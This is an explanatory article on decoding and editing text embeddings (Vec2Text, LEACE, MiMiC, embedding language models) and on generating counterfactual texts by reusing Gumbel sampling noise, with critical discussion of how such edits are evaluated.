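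Longer texts are much harder to recover exactly. With an OpenAI encoder, the share recovered exactly fell from 61% at 32 tokens to 8% at about 81 tokens. Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated these experiments with the released models and exactly recovered 94% of the Wikipedia passages and 8.1% of the 81-token texts. They also found that inverters work best near the length they were trained on, and the one trained on texts of up to 128 tokens exactly recovered only 4.8% of 32-token texts. Their results on unfamiliar kinds of text were often worse than in the original paper, possibly because the model versions and samples differed.

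Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on two newer commercial encoders and on GTR-base, then tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. The share of texts it recovered exactly ranged from 6% for code snippets with GTR-base to 47% for health-related prompts with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. They used at most five rounds of correction and did not search over several guesses. They also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, much longer than the test texts, so an inverter trained on texts of similar length might do better.

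The Yelp reviews that Tu and colleagues encoded averaged 96 words, which is well over 81 tokens. At that length, Vec2Text would usually return a review with different wording and some different details, even if f changed nothing.

### Erasing a concept or replacing it

The function f can either remove a concept from the embedding or swap one value of the concept for another. Belrose and colleagues introduced a method for removal in *LEACE* (2023). It makes the smallest change, measured by average squared distance, after which no linear classifier can predict the concept better than by giving every text the same answer. This happens exactly when the two groups have the same average embedding. If we know which group each text belongs to, the smallest such change is

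h' = h − (average of the text's group) + (average of all texts).

The standard version doesn't require a group label for each new text. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, for a concept with two values, this version removes at most one direction once the space has been rescaled so that the embeddings vary equally in every direction. A nonlinear classifier may still detect the concept.

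Erasing a concept doesn't steer the text towards either value of that concept. Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) note in *Representation Surgery* that a model that can no longer tell toxic text from harmless text might even produce more toxic text. They therefore looked for the smallest change that moves one group's representations onto the other's. If only the averages have to match, that change is adding the difference of means, which is ordinary steering.

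Their method MiMiC, short for "minimally modified counterfactuals", also matches the covariances, so that the moved group has the same spread as the target group:

h' = μ_target + W(h − μ_source)

Here the μs are the group averages and W is a matrix computed from the two covariances. In one dimension, W is the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose men's biographies have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 on some coordinate, and women's have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. A man's biography at 2 is one standard deviation above the men's average. Adding the difference of means would put it at 5, which is two standard deviations above the women's average and so rather unusual. MiMiC puts it at 4, one standard deviation above the women's average.

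"Minimally modified" refers to distance in the embedding space, and the resulting text can still differ in many ways. *MidSteer* (2026) describes methods like MiMiC as matching distributions, whereas its own method explicitly minimises changes unrelated to the concept. If women in a dataset are more often nurses and men more often surgeons, matching the distributions will tend to change people's occupations along with their gender. The difference of means has the same problem when the groups are unbalanced.

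### Biographies with the gender changed

In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025) combined these edits with Vec2Text. They used short biographies from the internet, each labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. They encoded the biographies with GTR-base and trained an inverter on texts of 64 tokens, slightly shorter than the median biography of 72. They tried LEACE, MiMiC and MiMiC+, a stronger version of MiMiC that pushes the embedding further along the line between the two group averages.

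The gender usually changed as intended. After MiMiC, annotators read 82% of women's biographies as men's, up from 3%, and 86% of men's biographies as women's, up from 10%.

Avitan and colleagues checked fluency by measuring perplexity under two language models. They included biographies that had been encoded and inverted without an edit, which shows the effect of the inverter alone.

| Text | Perplexity, Mistral 7B | Perplexity, GPT-2 |
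|---|---|---|
| Original biographies | 22.6 | 104.7 |
| Decoded without an edit | 18.2 | 52.6 |
| LEACE | 18.8 | 53.4 |
| MiMiC | 18.3 | 51.6 |
| MiMiC+ | 19.1 | 48.8 |

The edits barely changed the perplexity, but decoding without any edit already made the texts more predictable than the originals. The inverter evidently replaces unusual wording with more common wording, so a low perplexity is weak evidence that the edit worked well.

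Human readers noticed a loss of quality. When MiMiC turned women's biographies into men's, readers found the original more readable in 71 of 100 pairs and the new version in 21. In the other direction, they chose the original in 41 pairs and the new version in 44. Avitan and colleagues report a significant loss of readability only for edits from female to male. But they tested whether readers preferred the original in more than half of all pairs, which counts ties against the original. For LEACE on women's biographies, readers preferred the original 55 times and the new version 16 times, yet the difference was not significant under this test. Readers also preferred the original's grammar more often in all six comparisons. They never saw unedited reconstructions, so we can't tell how much of the damage came from the inverter.

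### Facts that change along with the gender

One biography describes a male lawyer in Florida whom a guide called Super Lawyers selected. The three edits gave these versions:

| Version | Gender | Year of selection | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | male | 2017–2018 | a variety of issues |
| LEACE | male | 2018 | a variety of practice areas |
| MiMiC | female | 2016 | employment, property, bankruptcy and family law |
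| MiMiC+ | female | 2016 | family law, including child custody |

All three versions also leave out that the lawyer is allowed to practise before the Florida courts. If a classifier rated the original and the MiMiC+ version differently, the cause could be the gender, the year, the missing qualification or the switch to family law.

Some of these changes are probably inverter errors. Avitan and colleagues say their inverter often alters numbers and places even without an edit. The inverter also seems to lose information about people's occupations. A classifier trained to predict occupations from unedited reconstructions was right 81.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for one trained on the originals.

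The unedited reconstruction is therefore a better baseline for an edited text than the original is. In one pair, the reconstruction describes a male medical practitioner in Arkansas with the credentials "MD", while the MiMiC+ version describes a woman with the credentials "RN" (registered nurse). In another, "Dr." becomes "Ms." even though the woman still has a doctorate. A MiMiC edit meant to make a nurse's biography male leaves her gender unchanged but changes her master's degree from nursing to cardiology.

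Avitan and colleagues compared word frequencies in the edited texts and the unedited reconstructions, and found systematic differences that random inverter errors alone wouldn't produce. Changing men to women made "maternal", "newborn" and "domestic" more frequent and "enterprise" and "hardware" less frequent. Changing women to men made "developer" and "managers" more frequent.

They take this as evidence that the encoder associates gender with subtle cues such as occupation. However, they trained the inverter on these biographies, so it could have learned the same stereotypes. Given an embedding that clearly indicates a woman but is vague about her job, it might write "nurse" because that is common among the women in its training data. One could separate the two explanations by training a classifier to predict occupation from embeddings and checking whether the occupation had already changed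 before decoding.

The unedited reconstruction may also understate the inverter's errors on edited embeddings, which may be less like the ones it was trained on. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) added a little random noise to GTR-base embeddings, leaving a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the originals. The BLEU score of the texts Vec2Text decoded fell from 63 to 13. Training a network to remove the noise before decoding raised it to 49. An edit like MiMiC may do less damage, because it isn't random and is designed to move embeddings to a region where real ones lie. The autoencoder of Pathak and colleagues tolerated much more noise, but its code had about 229,000 numbers instead of 768.

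Imperfect texts like these can still be useful for training, which draws on many examples and doesn't depend on a single pair of texts the way an explanation of one decision does. When Avitan and colleagues added MiMiC+ versions to the training data of an occupation classifier, a measure of how differently it treated men and women fell from 14.3 to 10.6, and the classifier's accuracy stayed within a percentage point of what it had been. Deleting pronouns and other gender markers reduced the measure only to 11.2.

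### Putting an embedding into a prompt

A larger language model can write much longer texts from an embedding than Vec2Text can. *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models* (Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues, 2023) introduced the embedding language model, which accepts an embedding as part of its prompt. A small network called an adapter converts the embedding into the kind of vector the language model uses for tokens. A prompt can then be ordinary words, such as "write a summary of the film", followed by the converted embedding.

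They trained their model on embeddings of films, computed from plot descriptions and reviews. The 24 training tasks included summarising the plot, writing a negative review and comparing two films. A larger language model wrote the training answers from the film's title, while the model in training received only the embedding. They trained the adapter first and then the whole model, because training everything at once didn't work. The finished model could also describe films that don't exist, such as one at a point between the embeddings of *Forrest Gump* and another film, or one whose embedding came from moving a real film's embedding in the direction of "funny".

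Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *ctELM*, built an open version for summaries of clinical trials, called abstracts. They connected Llama 3.1 8B to an encoder that represents a text as 1,024 numbers, and trained the model on five tasks:

- writing out the abstract
- writing one section of it
- summarising it in plain language
- listing five things two trials have in common
- listing five differences between them

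The abstracts average 304 tokens, far longer than the texts Vec2Text handles well. Unlike Tennenholtz and colleagues, the researchers could train the adapter and the language model together from the start.

They then moved embeddings along directions for the patients' sex and age, which they took from the weights of linear classifiers. To get the sex direction, they collected 25 trials with only male patients and 25 with only female patients, leaving out conditions that affect only one sex. GPT-4o rewrote each abstract for the opposite sex, so the male and female groups covered the same drugs and diseases. This should prevent the kind of mixing that affected the biographies.

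With a multiplier of about 1 or −1, the patients' sex changed in all the decoded abstracts. With smaller multipliers, some abstracts described trials of men, some described trials of women, and others included both sexes or specified neither. The age direction worked similarly, and moderate steps produced some abstracts about patients of intermediate age. But GPT-4o checked only the sex or age in the decoded abstracts, so this doesn't show that the drugs, doses and findings stayed the same.

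In a separate test, Ondov and colleagues averaged the embeddings of two randomly chosen trials and had the model write an abstract from the result. Two medical experts, both co-authors of the paper, saw each generated abstract next to a real one and had to pick the real one. They picked the generated abstract in 44% of 50 pairs, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. With the best version of Vec2Text, they picked the generated abstract in one of 50 pairs, even though Vec2Text was decoding the embeddings of real abstracts.

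### When the decoder supplies the plausibility

Ondov and colleagues conclude that their model has learned which clinical trials are plausible. That may be true, but it doesn't show that the averaged embeddings mean anything. A decoder trained to write plausible abstracts may produce one from any vector, using general patterns it learned from abstracts to fill in what the vector doesn't specify.

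Their automated version of the test, with GPT-4o in place of the experts, fits this explanation. The model's text fooled GPT-4o 39% of the time with embeddings of real abstracts, 40% with averaged embeddings, and 38% and 40% with embeddings moved along the sex and age directions. If the score depended much on how meaningful the vector was, real embeddings should have scored higher than averages of two unrelated trials.

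The individual texts also suggest that the decoder fills gaps. One average combined a trial of melatonin for irritable bowel syndrome with a trial of clozapine for schizophrenia. The decoded study was sensible but included neither drug. It tested whether patients with irritable bowel syndrome respond better to a type of antidepressant if they have depressive symptoms. Another average combined a trial on opioids and the bladder with one on indigestion. The decoded text reported that an injection of diamorphine helps with constipation, but diamorphine is an opioid, and opioids usually cause constipation.

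The LEACE results are even clearer evidence, although Avitan and colleagues don't use them this way. After LEACE had removed gender from the embeddings, annotators read 66% of the women's biographies as male and 26% as female, compared with 64% and 32% of the men's. The two groups came out nearly the same, so the erasure seems to have worked. Yet more than nine in ten texts still described someone of a definite gender. The inverter had to write "he" or "she", and it wrote "he" about two thirds of the time regardless of the person's original gender. A reader couldn't tell from a single decoded biography that the embedding no longer specified gender.

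The decoder doesn't supply all of the content, however. Seputis and colleagues tested Vec2Text on leaked passwords, and it exactly recovered 36% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones. A decoder couldn't fill in a long random password from its knowledge of English, so at least in those cases the information came from the embedding. The sex and age directions also changed the trials as expected, which couldn't happen if the decoder ignored the vector. A decoded text therefore mixes what the vector specifies with what the decoder adds, and its fluency doesn't help to separate the two.

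Giving the decoder random embeddings, or embeddings of unrelated texts, would show how well it writes without the right embedding. If experts found the resulting abstracts equally convincing, the 44% would only measure how well the model writes abstracts. Elaasar and Lopes acknowledge that they didn't run this comparison, so they can't say how much of their inverters' success comes from the embedding.

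### What re-embedding can check

One reply to the objection is to encode the decoded text again and see whether its embedding is close to the edited one. Tennenholtz and colleagues call this semantic consistency:

semantic consistency = cos(encode(s'), f(encode(s)))

A fluent text about the wrong subject should score low. The check doesn't need an original text, so it also works for films and trials that don't exist. Tennenholtz and colleagues found that the score generally fell as they moved film embeddings further along a concept direction, which would be expected if the embeddings were leaving the region occupied by real films.

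A low cosine similarity is therefore a useful warning, but a high one can occur even when the decoded text differs from the original. For the 81-token texts, Vec2Text reached a cosine similarity of 0.99 but reproduced only 8% of them exactly. Wang and colleagues compared several inverters on an encoder called GTE-base, including ZSInvert, which searches directly for tokens whose embedding matches the target. Word overlap here ranges from 0 to 1.

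| Method | Input embedding | Cosine similarity | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZSInvert | noisy | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | noisy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Vec2Text | clean | 0.92 | 0.76 |

ZSInvert had the highest similarity but recovered by far the fewest words. Wang and colleagues describe its texts as often hard to read, so the low word overlap probably doesn't mean that it produced good paraphrases. A method that searches for high similarity can find strange texts that happen to have the right embedding, much as a gradient search finds adversarial images. Vec2Text's search also selects guesses by their similarity to the target, so that similarity isn't an independent check on its output.

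When Ondov and colleagues decoded unedited embeddings of clinical trial abstracts, the similarity was about 0.86. But when a language model judged whether each decoded abstract described the same trial as the original, the average score was only 0.34 out of 1. The fluency score was 0.92. The errors included replacing an anti-nausea drug with a similar one, changing 463 patients to 1,000, and changing "daily interruption of sedation" to "daily sedation", which is nearly the opposite treatment.

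People's ratings of the film descriptions didn't follow the similarity closely either. Descriptions of what two films have in common had a similarity of 0.86, but raters gave them only 0.37 out of 1 for agreement with the plots. On a related task, comparing a film with its nearest neighbours, the similarity was lower, at 0.77, but the rating was higher, at 0.91.

The score is also hard to interpret because an edit may be small compared with the decoder's errors. Suppose an embedding has length 1 and an edit adds a vector of length 0.3 at right angles to it. The cosine similarity between the old and new embeddings is 1/√1.09, or about 0.96. A decoder that ignored the edit and returned the original text would score 0.96, well above the 0.86 for clinical trials.

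A better check would compare the decoded text's embedding with the original and edited embeddings, and measure how far the text has moved along the concept direction. Even that can miss details that have little effect on the embedding, such as the number of patients. Someone explaining a restaurant classifier would still have to read the new review next to a reconstruction from the unedited embedding, check whether the dish, the price and the customer's plans to return are the same, and run the classifier on both texts.

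## Separating the effect of steering from sampling noise

Decoding an unedited embedding gives a baseline for judging an edited one, but an ordinary language model provides no such baseline. If it writes one restaurant review without steering and another with steering, the two may differ mostly because the model sampled different tokens by chance.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about a model's favourite colour. The model answers that it is blue, the colour of the sea. When someone changes "blue" to "purple" and the model continues from there with new random draws, it thanks the user for asking. The new colour may not be the cause, because the model may also thank the user if it continues from "blue" a second time. When the model reuses the original random draws, the purple answer mentions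 lavender. It keeps the structure of the first answer and changes only what depends on the colour.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a hospital patient to explain the three levels of causal reasoning distinguished by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Association concerns patterns in past records, such as which treatments went with which outcomes. Intervention concerns what happens when a doctor chooses a treatment for a new patient. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a case that is already over, such as when a patient recovered after one treatment but could have been given another.

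No trial can settle the last question, because nobody can treat the same patient twice in identical circumstances. We can come much closer with a language model, because the circumstances are the prompt, the weights and a list of random numbers, and a computer can use the same list again.

Steering a model and sampling from it is an intervention, which shows what sort of text the steered model writes. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2025) points out that it can't show what a given text would have been if the steered model had written it. That text would be a counterfactual in a stricter sense than in a counterfactual explanation, which only needs a changed input that gets a different answer. But a pair of texts that differ only because of the steering would be very useful for explanation too.

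### Splitting a random choice into score and noise

Softmax gives each token a probability but doesn't specify how to make the draw. The Gumbel-max trick is one way to do it. For every token v in the vocabulary, it takes the model's score s_v, adds a random number g_v, and picks the largest total:

chosen token = the v with the largest s_v + g_v

To get each g_v, one draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes −log(−log u). The results follow a Gumbel distribution, and about nine in ten of them lie between −1 and 3. With this noise, the trick picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. All the randomness is in the noise, so the same scores and noise always give the same text.

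Suppose a model is writing a biography and the next word must be "he" or "she", with scores of 2 and 1. The draws u = 0.80 and u = 0.44 give noise of 1.5 and 0.2. Steering then swaps the two scores.

| | "he" | "she" | Chosen word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 | he |
| Steered model, same noise | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 2 + 0.2 = 2.2 | he |

The counterfactual word is still "he", because steering put "she" ahead by 1 but the noise added 1.3 more to "he" than to "she". A fresh sample from the steered model would give "she" 73% of the time, and anyone comparing that "she" with the original would probably conclude that steering had changed the pronoun.

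With other noise, the word does change. Of all the biographies in which the original model wrote "he", 63% switch to "she" under steering. Those that already had "she" all keep it, because steering only made "she" more likely. In total, 73% of the steered biographies have "she", the same as with fresh sampling, so reusing the noise doesn't alter how often the steered model writes each word. It only changes which original each steered text is paired with. Fresh sampling would change 27% of the "she" biographies to "he", even though the steering favors "she".

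### Recovering the noise behind a finished text

Anyone who generates the original text can save the noise. Chatzi and colleagues store the state of the random number generator at each step and recreate the noise from it. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the same idea to a language-model agent that acts in an environment. The agent's own noise is known, but a separate network has to estimate the randomness in the environment's response.

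Ravfogel and colleagues developed a method for texts whose noise nobody saved. Many different noise values would have led to the same words, so the method draws at random from the values that fit. For each token in the text, it does the following:

1. Run the original model on the preceding text to get the scores.
2. Draw a total for the token that is actually in the text, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + …), where the sum covers the whole vocabulary.
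3. Draw a total for every other token, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's score, allowing only values below the first total.
4. Subtract the scores from the totals. What remains is the noise.

In the biography, the shift in step 2 is log(e² + e¹) = 2.31. If the draw is 3.5, the noise for "he" is 3.5 − 2 = 1.5. The total for "she" must then be below 3.5, and a draw of 1.2 gives noise of 1.2 − 1 = 0.2. The steered model then generates its own text, adding the recovered noise to its scores at each step. A second sample of the noise might lead it to write "she", so each sample gives one possible counterfactual, and several samples show how consistent the result is.

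If the steering strength is zero, the method returns the original text word for word, so every difference between the original and steered texts comes from the change to the model.

However, the noise is tied to positions in the text. If "rude waiter" becomes "very friendly waiter", the noise that favoured "waiter" as the second word now applies to the choice of "friendly", and every later word gets the noise originally used for the word after it. From that point on, reusing the noise preserves little more of the original than a fresh sample would.

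### Side effects on unrelated text

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to measure how much a change to a model affects text that has nothing to do with the change. They tested GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B with three kinds of change:

- MEMIT, which edits a model's weights to alter a single fact. One edit moved the Louvre from Paris to Rome, and another moved koalas from Australia to New Zealand.
- Steering, either towards honesty or, using the MiMiC method, from male to female biographies.
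- Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions.

They took the first five words of 500 random Wikipedia sentences, let the original model continue each one for up to 25 tokens, and generated the counterfactual continuation. They then measured the edit distance, the share of the text one must insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other. Few of these sentences concern the Louvre, koalas or gender, so an ideal change would leave nearly all of them as they were.

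The two MEMIT edits changed the text by an edit distance of 10–15%, less than steering or instruction tuning did. The paper includes five random pairs of samples for each change, which show how large the difference is.

| Change | Model | Continuations left identical |
|---|---|---|
| Louvre edit | GPT2-XL | 4 of 5 |
| Koala edit | GPT2-XL | 4 of 5 |
| Gender steering | GPT2-XL | 0 of 5 |
| Gender steering | Llama 3 8B | 0 of 5 |
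| Honesty steering | Llama 3 8B | 0 of 5 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3 8B | 0 of 5 |

The koala edit changed only one sentence, which is about where a moth lives. The original model put the moth in Mexico and Central America, and the edited model put it in Switzerland and northern Italy. The edit seems to have affected what the model writes about animal habitats more generally. Honesty steering changed which album the model named for a song, a change with no obvious connection to honesty.

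Some of the distance for Llama may come from differences in length. In the samples, its steered continuations are often much longer than the originals, and the text beyond the original's end is sampled with fresh noise.

Even with the noise held fixed, changing one word can change later ones, because the model continues from the words it has already chosen. In an example from Chatzi and colleagues, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a magical island and loses everything. They renamed the captain Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. The story diverged after a few words when they used fresh noise. With the original noise, the next sentence stayed the same, but the captain ended up reunited with a lost love. Deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words. In a test with 2,000 questions and two models, reusing the noise after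 changing one token kept the rest of the answer closer to the original than fresh sampling did.

Side effects can also outweigh the intended effect. Ravfogel and colleagues include five samples of GPT2-XL steered from male towards female on biographies of professors, the kind of text they had used to compute the steering. None of the five steered versions has a female pronoun, and one changes "she" to "he". An education researcher becomes a microbiologist, and most of the other professors move to a different university. Five samples are too few to tell how well the steering works on average, but because the noise was held fixed, the steering caused these changes.

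### Moving the Louvre

Ravfogel and colleagues then looked at text that the Louvre edit was supposed to change. They had the original GPT2-XL write about the museum and kept the 75 sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. The Louvre was in Rome in 54.6% of the counterfactuals, and the other 45.4% still mentioned Paris.

Part of the 45.4% may come from the prompts. Three of the 13 openings contain the word "Paris", as in "While in Paris, I attended a guided tour of the", so any continuation mentions Paris. In the other ten, the edit may have been too weak to overcome noise that favoured Paris, as with "he" in the biography.

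Other details changed along with the city. One original sentence falsely has a Bernard le Gendre founding the Louvre in Paris in 1308, and its counterfactual, also false, has Pope Hadrian founding it in Rome in 1108. Ravfogel and colleagues count this as a failure to make a minimal change, and suggest that it reflects either side effects of the edit or the model's associations between cities and other facts.

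It's debatable whether the founder should have stayed the same, since a museum in medieval Rome would more plausibly have been founded by a pope than by a Frenchman. The method correctly shows what the edited model would have generated with the same noise, but it can't distinguish a sensible consequence of the move from an arbitrary one.

### The model's probabilities don't determine the noise

Gumbel noise is only one way to draw from a given set of probabilities, and other ways lead to different counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show this with an example that has four outcomes. Here are their probabilities with words in place of numbered outcomes:

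| Next word | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| rude | 0.25 | 0 |
| slow | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| polite | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| friendly | 0.20 | 0.50 |

A simple way to draw a word is to lay the four words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, giving each a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point. Suppose the original word was "slow". With the words in the table's order, the point was between 0.25 and 0.5. After steering, that stretch belongs to "polite", so the counterfactual word is "polite". If "friendly" comes before "polite" on the line, the same stretch belongs to "friendly". Both orders give the right probabilities before and after steering, so no amount of sampling from the two models can show which order is correct.

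"Polite" is an odd answer, because steering made it less likely while leaving "slow" as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag therefore propose a condition called counterfactual stability. The sampled word may change only if steering multiplied the new word's probability by a larger factor than the original word's. Sampling with Gumbel noise always satisfies this condition. In the example, "slow" stays "slow" 77% of the time and changes to "friendly" the other 23%.

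The main argument for Gumbel noise is its stability. Chatzi and colleagues compared Gumbel noise with the line method, using the model's whole vocabulary in a fixed order. Both methods kept the counterfactuals closer to the originals than fresh sampling did, and Gumbel noise kept them closest.

Ravfogel and colleagues also argue from the psychology of choice. In a model Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and people choose the option with the highest total. If a language model chooses tokens this way, with independent noise from the same distribution for each token, only Gumbel noise gives the softmax probabilities. But a language model need not choose this way, and Ravfogel and colleagues describe their reliance on Thurstone as largely an appeal to precedent.

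*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) notes that the standard sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements the Gumbel-max trick. When text comes from such a sampler, the computer used Gumbel noise to choose each token, which isn't true of a review that a person wrote.

Stability doesn't rule out every strange result. *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) gives the example of a treatment that raises the chance of the best outcome from 50% to 60%, lowers the chance of a middle outcome from 30% to 20%, and leaves the chance of a bad outcome at 20%. In the example, a patient had the middle outcome without treatment. Stability allows the patient's counterfactual outcome with treatment to be bad, because the probability of the bad outcome stayed the same while that of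 the middle one fell. A doctor who knew that the treatment never makes anyone worse would reject this answer. Similarly, steering towards friendliness could make a particular review ruder without violating the stability condition.

Other kinds of noise besides Gumbel noise also satisfy stability. Lorberbom and colleagues prove that Gumbel noise keeps the original outcome as often as any method could when there are two options, but not always when there are more. In the four-word example, another mechanism could keep "slow" every time. Lorberbom and colleagues also prove that no single mechanism is best for every change in the probabilities, and they instead train mechanisms for particular purposes, such as making estimates less variable.

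Haugh and Singal recommend calculating the lowest and highest answers that any mechanism could give. In the biography example, the chance that a text with "he" keeps its pronoun is between 0% and 37%. Gumbel noise gives the 37%, and a mechanism that turns every "he" into "she" and every "she" into "he" gives the 0%. Few people would find that second mechanism reasonable, but the probabilities alone don't rule it out.

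The choice of mechanism doesn't affect averages. Steering makes 73% of the biographies use "she" whichever mechanism one assumes. When measuring such an average, sharing noise only reduces the number of texts needed. Estimating how much steering reduces "he" takes 37% fewer pairs of texts with shared Gumbel noise than with separate noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found reductions of up to 75% when they compared language models on three standard benchmarks. The choice matters when someone wants to know what would have happened to one particular review, but hardly matters for finding out whether steering generally raises a classifier's ratings.

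### Noise for texts that people wrote

McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Gumbel Machine*, used recovered noise to improve students' writing while keeping it recognisable. They gave a language model the student's text, a marking scheme and a target score, and recovered the noise as if the model had written the original. When generating the new version, they multiplied the noise by a number β:

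chosen token = the v with the largest s_v + βg_v

The experiments used β = 0.1 for school students' summaries and 0.05 for essays by university students learning English. Setting β = 1 would give the ordinary Gumbel-max formula. With a smaller β, the noise serves to control similarity, and the result is no longer what the model would have written with the same random noise.

The table shows the effect of the noise on a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to write texts with a given score. Similarity is 1 minus the edit distance. Validity measures how well the score another language model gave the new text agreed with the target, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

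| | Summaries: similarity | Summaries: validity | Essays: similarity | Essays: validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without recovered noise | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| With recovered noise | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

For summaries, the noise made the new text somewhat more similar to the original with almost no loss of validity. For essays, similarity doubled but validity fell by a third. In the extreme case, at an earlier stage of training, the noise raised the similarity of the summaries to 0.80 and validity dropped to about zero. The model kept most of the original text and no longer changed the text's score in the intended direction.

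McNichols and colleagues note that students plan, revise and go back to earlier sentences, while the method assumes that they picked one token after another using the model's probabilities. Before the training, the model assigned the students' wording a low probability, so the recovered noise mostly reflected the gap between the model and the student. The same would apply to a restaurant review by a real customer. Its counterfactual would show what a steered model might have written if the unsteered model, rather than the customer, had written the original.

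### Holding the meaning fixed instead

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi et al., 2025) objects that reusing token noise favors the same token rather than the same meaning. In its example, a player in a text game meets a bear and can choose option 1, 2 or 3. A language model picks option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront it. Reusing the token noise from the first scene makes the model more likely to pick "2" again, although hiding was cautious and confronting the lion would be reckless.

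Their method holds a high-level property of the text fixed, which they call an abstraction. In the game it could be whether the action is cautious, and in a biography it could be the person's profession. The method has three steps:

1. Identify the property in the original text and infer noise that is consistent with it, ignoring the exact words.
2. Use that noise to work out which value the property would probably have in the changed model or situation.
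3. Sample texts from the changed model, giving more weight to those that have that value.

This only requires samples, so it also works with models whose scores are hidden. But it takes many samples, and someone has to choose the property. It also still relies on an assumption about noise, though only for a few professions or emotions instead of every token in the vocabulary.

Pona and colleagues tested this on 250 biographies, steering GPT2-XL from male to female using Ravfogel and colleagues' method. The most likely profession changed in 4% of cases, compared with 40% when they reused token noise. The two approaches produced similar proportions of male and female pronouns, so preserving the profession didn't undo the steering. When another language model chose the categories instead, the figures were 12% and 38%. In a second test, they replaced the last token of a prompt from a Reddit comment.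 The main emotion of GPT2-XL's continuation changed in 2% of cases with their method and 32% with token noise.

These figures favour their method almost by design, since the same classifier selects texts with the right profession and determines whether the profession stayed the same. The classifier can also be wrong. In one example, the original text is about a reporter from New Jersey who founded a news website, and the version with token noise is about a woman with a law degree who is now managing editor of a column. The classifier labelled her an attorney, so this counted as a change of profession, but a reader might well say she is still a journalist.

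The abstract counterfactual for the same text describes a Ms. Williams, a public television reporter who has worked in Israel and Moscow. Her profession is the same, but the website, the career history and almost all the wording are different. Neither version would work as a minimal edit, because token noise preserved just two more words after the prompt and the abstract method preserved only the specified property.

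With steering switched off, token noise returns the original biography exactly, but the abstract method returns some biography of a journalist. A difference between the abstract method's output and the original may therefore be due to sampling.

For the restaurant review, the abstract method could in principle preserve the food, the price and the customer's plans to return, given a reliable classifier for each. It would not preserve anything else, such as the review's length or a joke in the second sentence. Using token noise requires no list of properties, but it preserves these things only until the first inserted word. The two methods could be combined by generating many counterfactuals with different draws of token noise and keeping those in which the listed properties stay the same. A person would still have to check for changes in properties that aren't listed.

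## Using language models to explain decisions by counterfactual texts

A friendliness direction comes from the generator, so moving a text along it also changes whatever else the generator changes when it writes about friendly waiters. The classifier we want to explain may not use friendliness at all.

Say that a steered model rewrites restaurant reviews, always making the waiter friendly and also praising the dessert in half of the rewrites. Say also that the classifier ignores waiters and adds one star for a good dessert. The average rating then rises by

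1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 stars,

and anyone who goes by the direction's name will credit the waiter. The frequencies, 1 and 0.5, describe the generator. The effects on the rating, 0 and 1, describe the classifier.

Steering can also miss a cue that the classifier uses. If the classifier lowers the rating whenever a review mentions the manager, but steering never adds or removes such a mention, the counterfactual texts won't reveal the cue.

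### Tying the generator to the explained model

The easiest fix is to test each change separately. People can compare the steered texts with the original review, make each change on its own in the original, and run the classifier on every version. If only the dessert detail raises the rating, "friendliness" is the wrong explanation for the classifier's decision, even if it describes the steering well.

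Another repair is to let the explained model choose the changes, by following its gradients. A third is to train the generator together with the explained model, which made all the difference for StylEx on retinas. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe text generators that learn from the classifier in a similar way. For each training text x, the generator produces a counterfactual c, and training minimises

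distance(x, c) + λ × loss(f(c), y'),

where f is the classifier and y' the desired answer. These are the two terms of the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, but the generator learns from a whole collection of texts and can then write a counterfactual in one go. The survey warns that it may do badly on unusual sentences, and that users can't control which words it changes.

The mismatch is smaller when the model being explained also generates the texts, because the concept direction then comes from that model. Some mismatch remains, because a model can represent a property without using it to produce the answer in question.

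### Searching the explained model's own latent space

An early attempt to use the classifier's gradients on text came from Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*. Their classifiers were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that learn by filling in blanks. The method begins with the starting vectors e₁, e₂, … of the text's tokens and looks for altered vectors e'₁, e'₂, … that minimise

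loss(f(e'), y') + |e'₁ − e₁| + |e'₂ − e₂| + …

The loss pushes the classifier towards the desired answer, while the other terms keep most of the vectors where they were.

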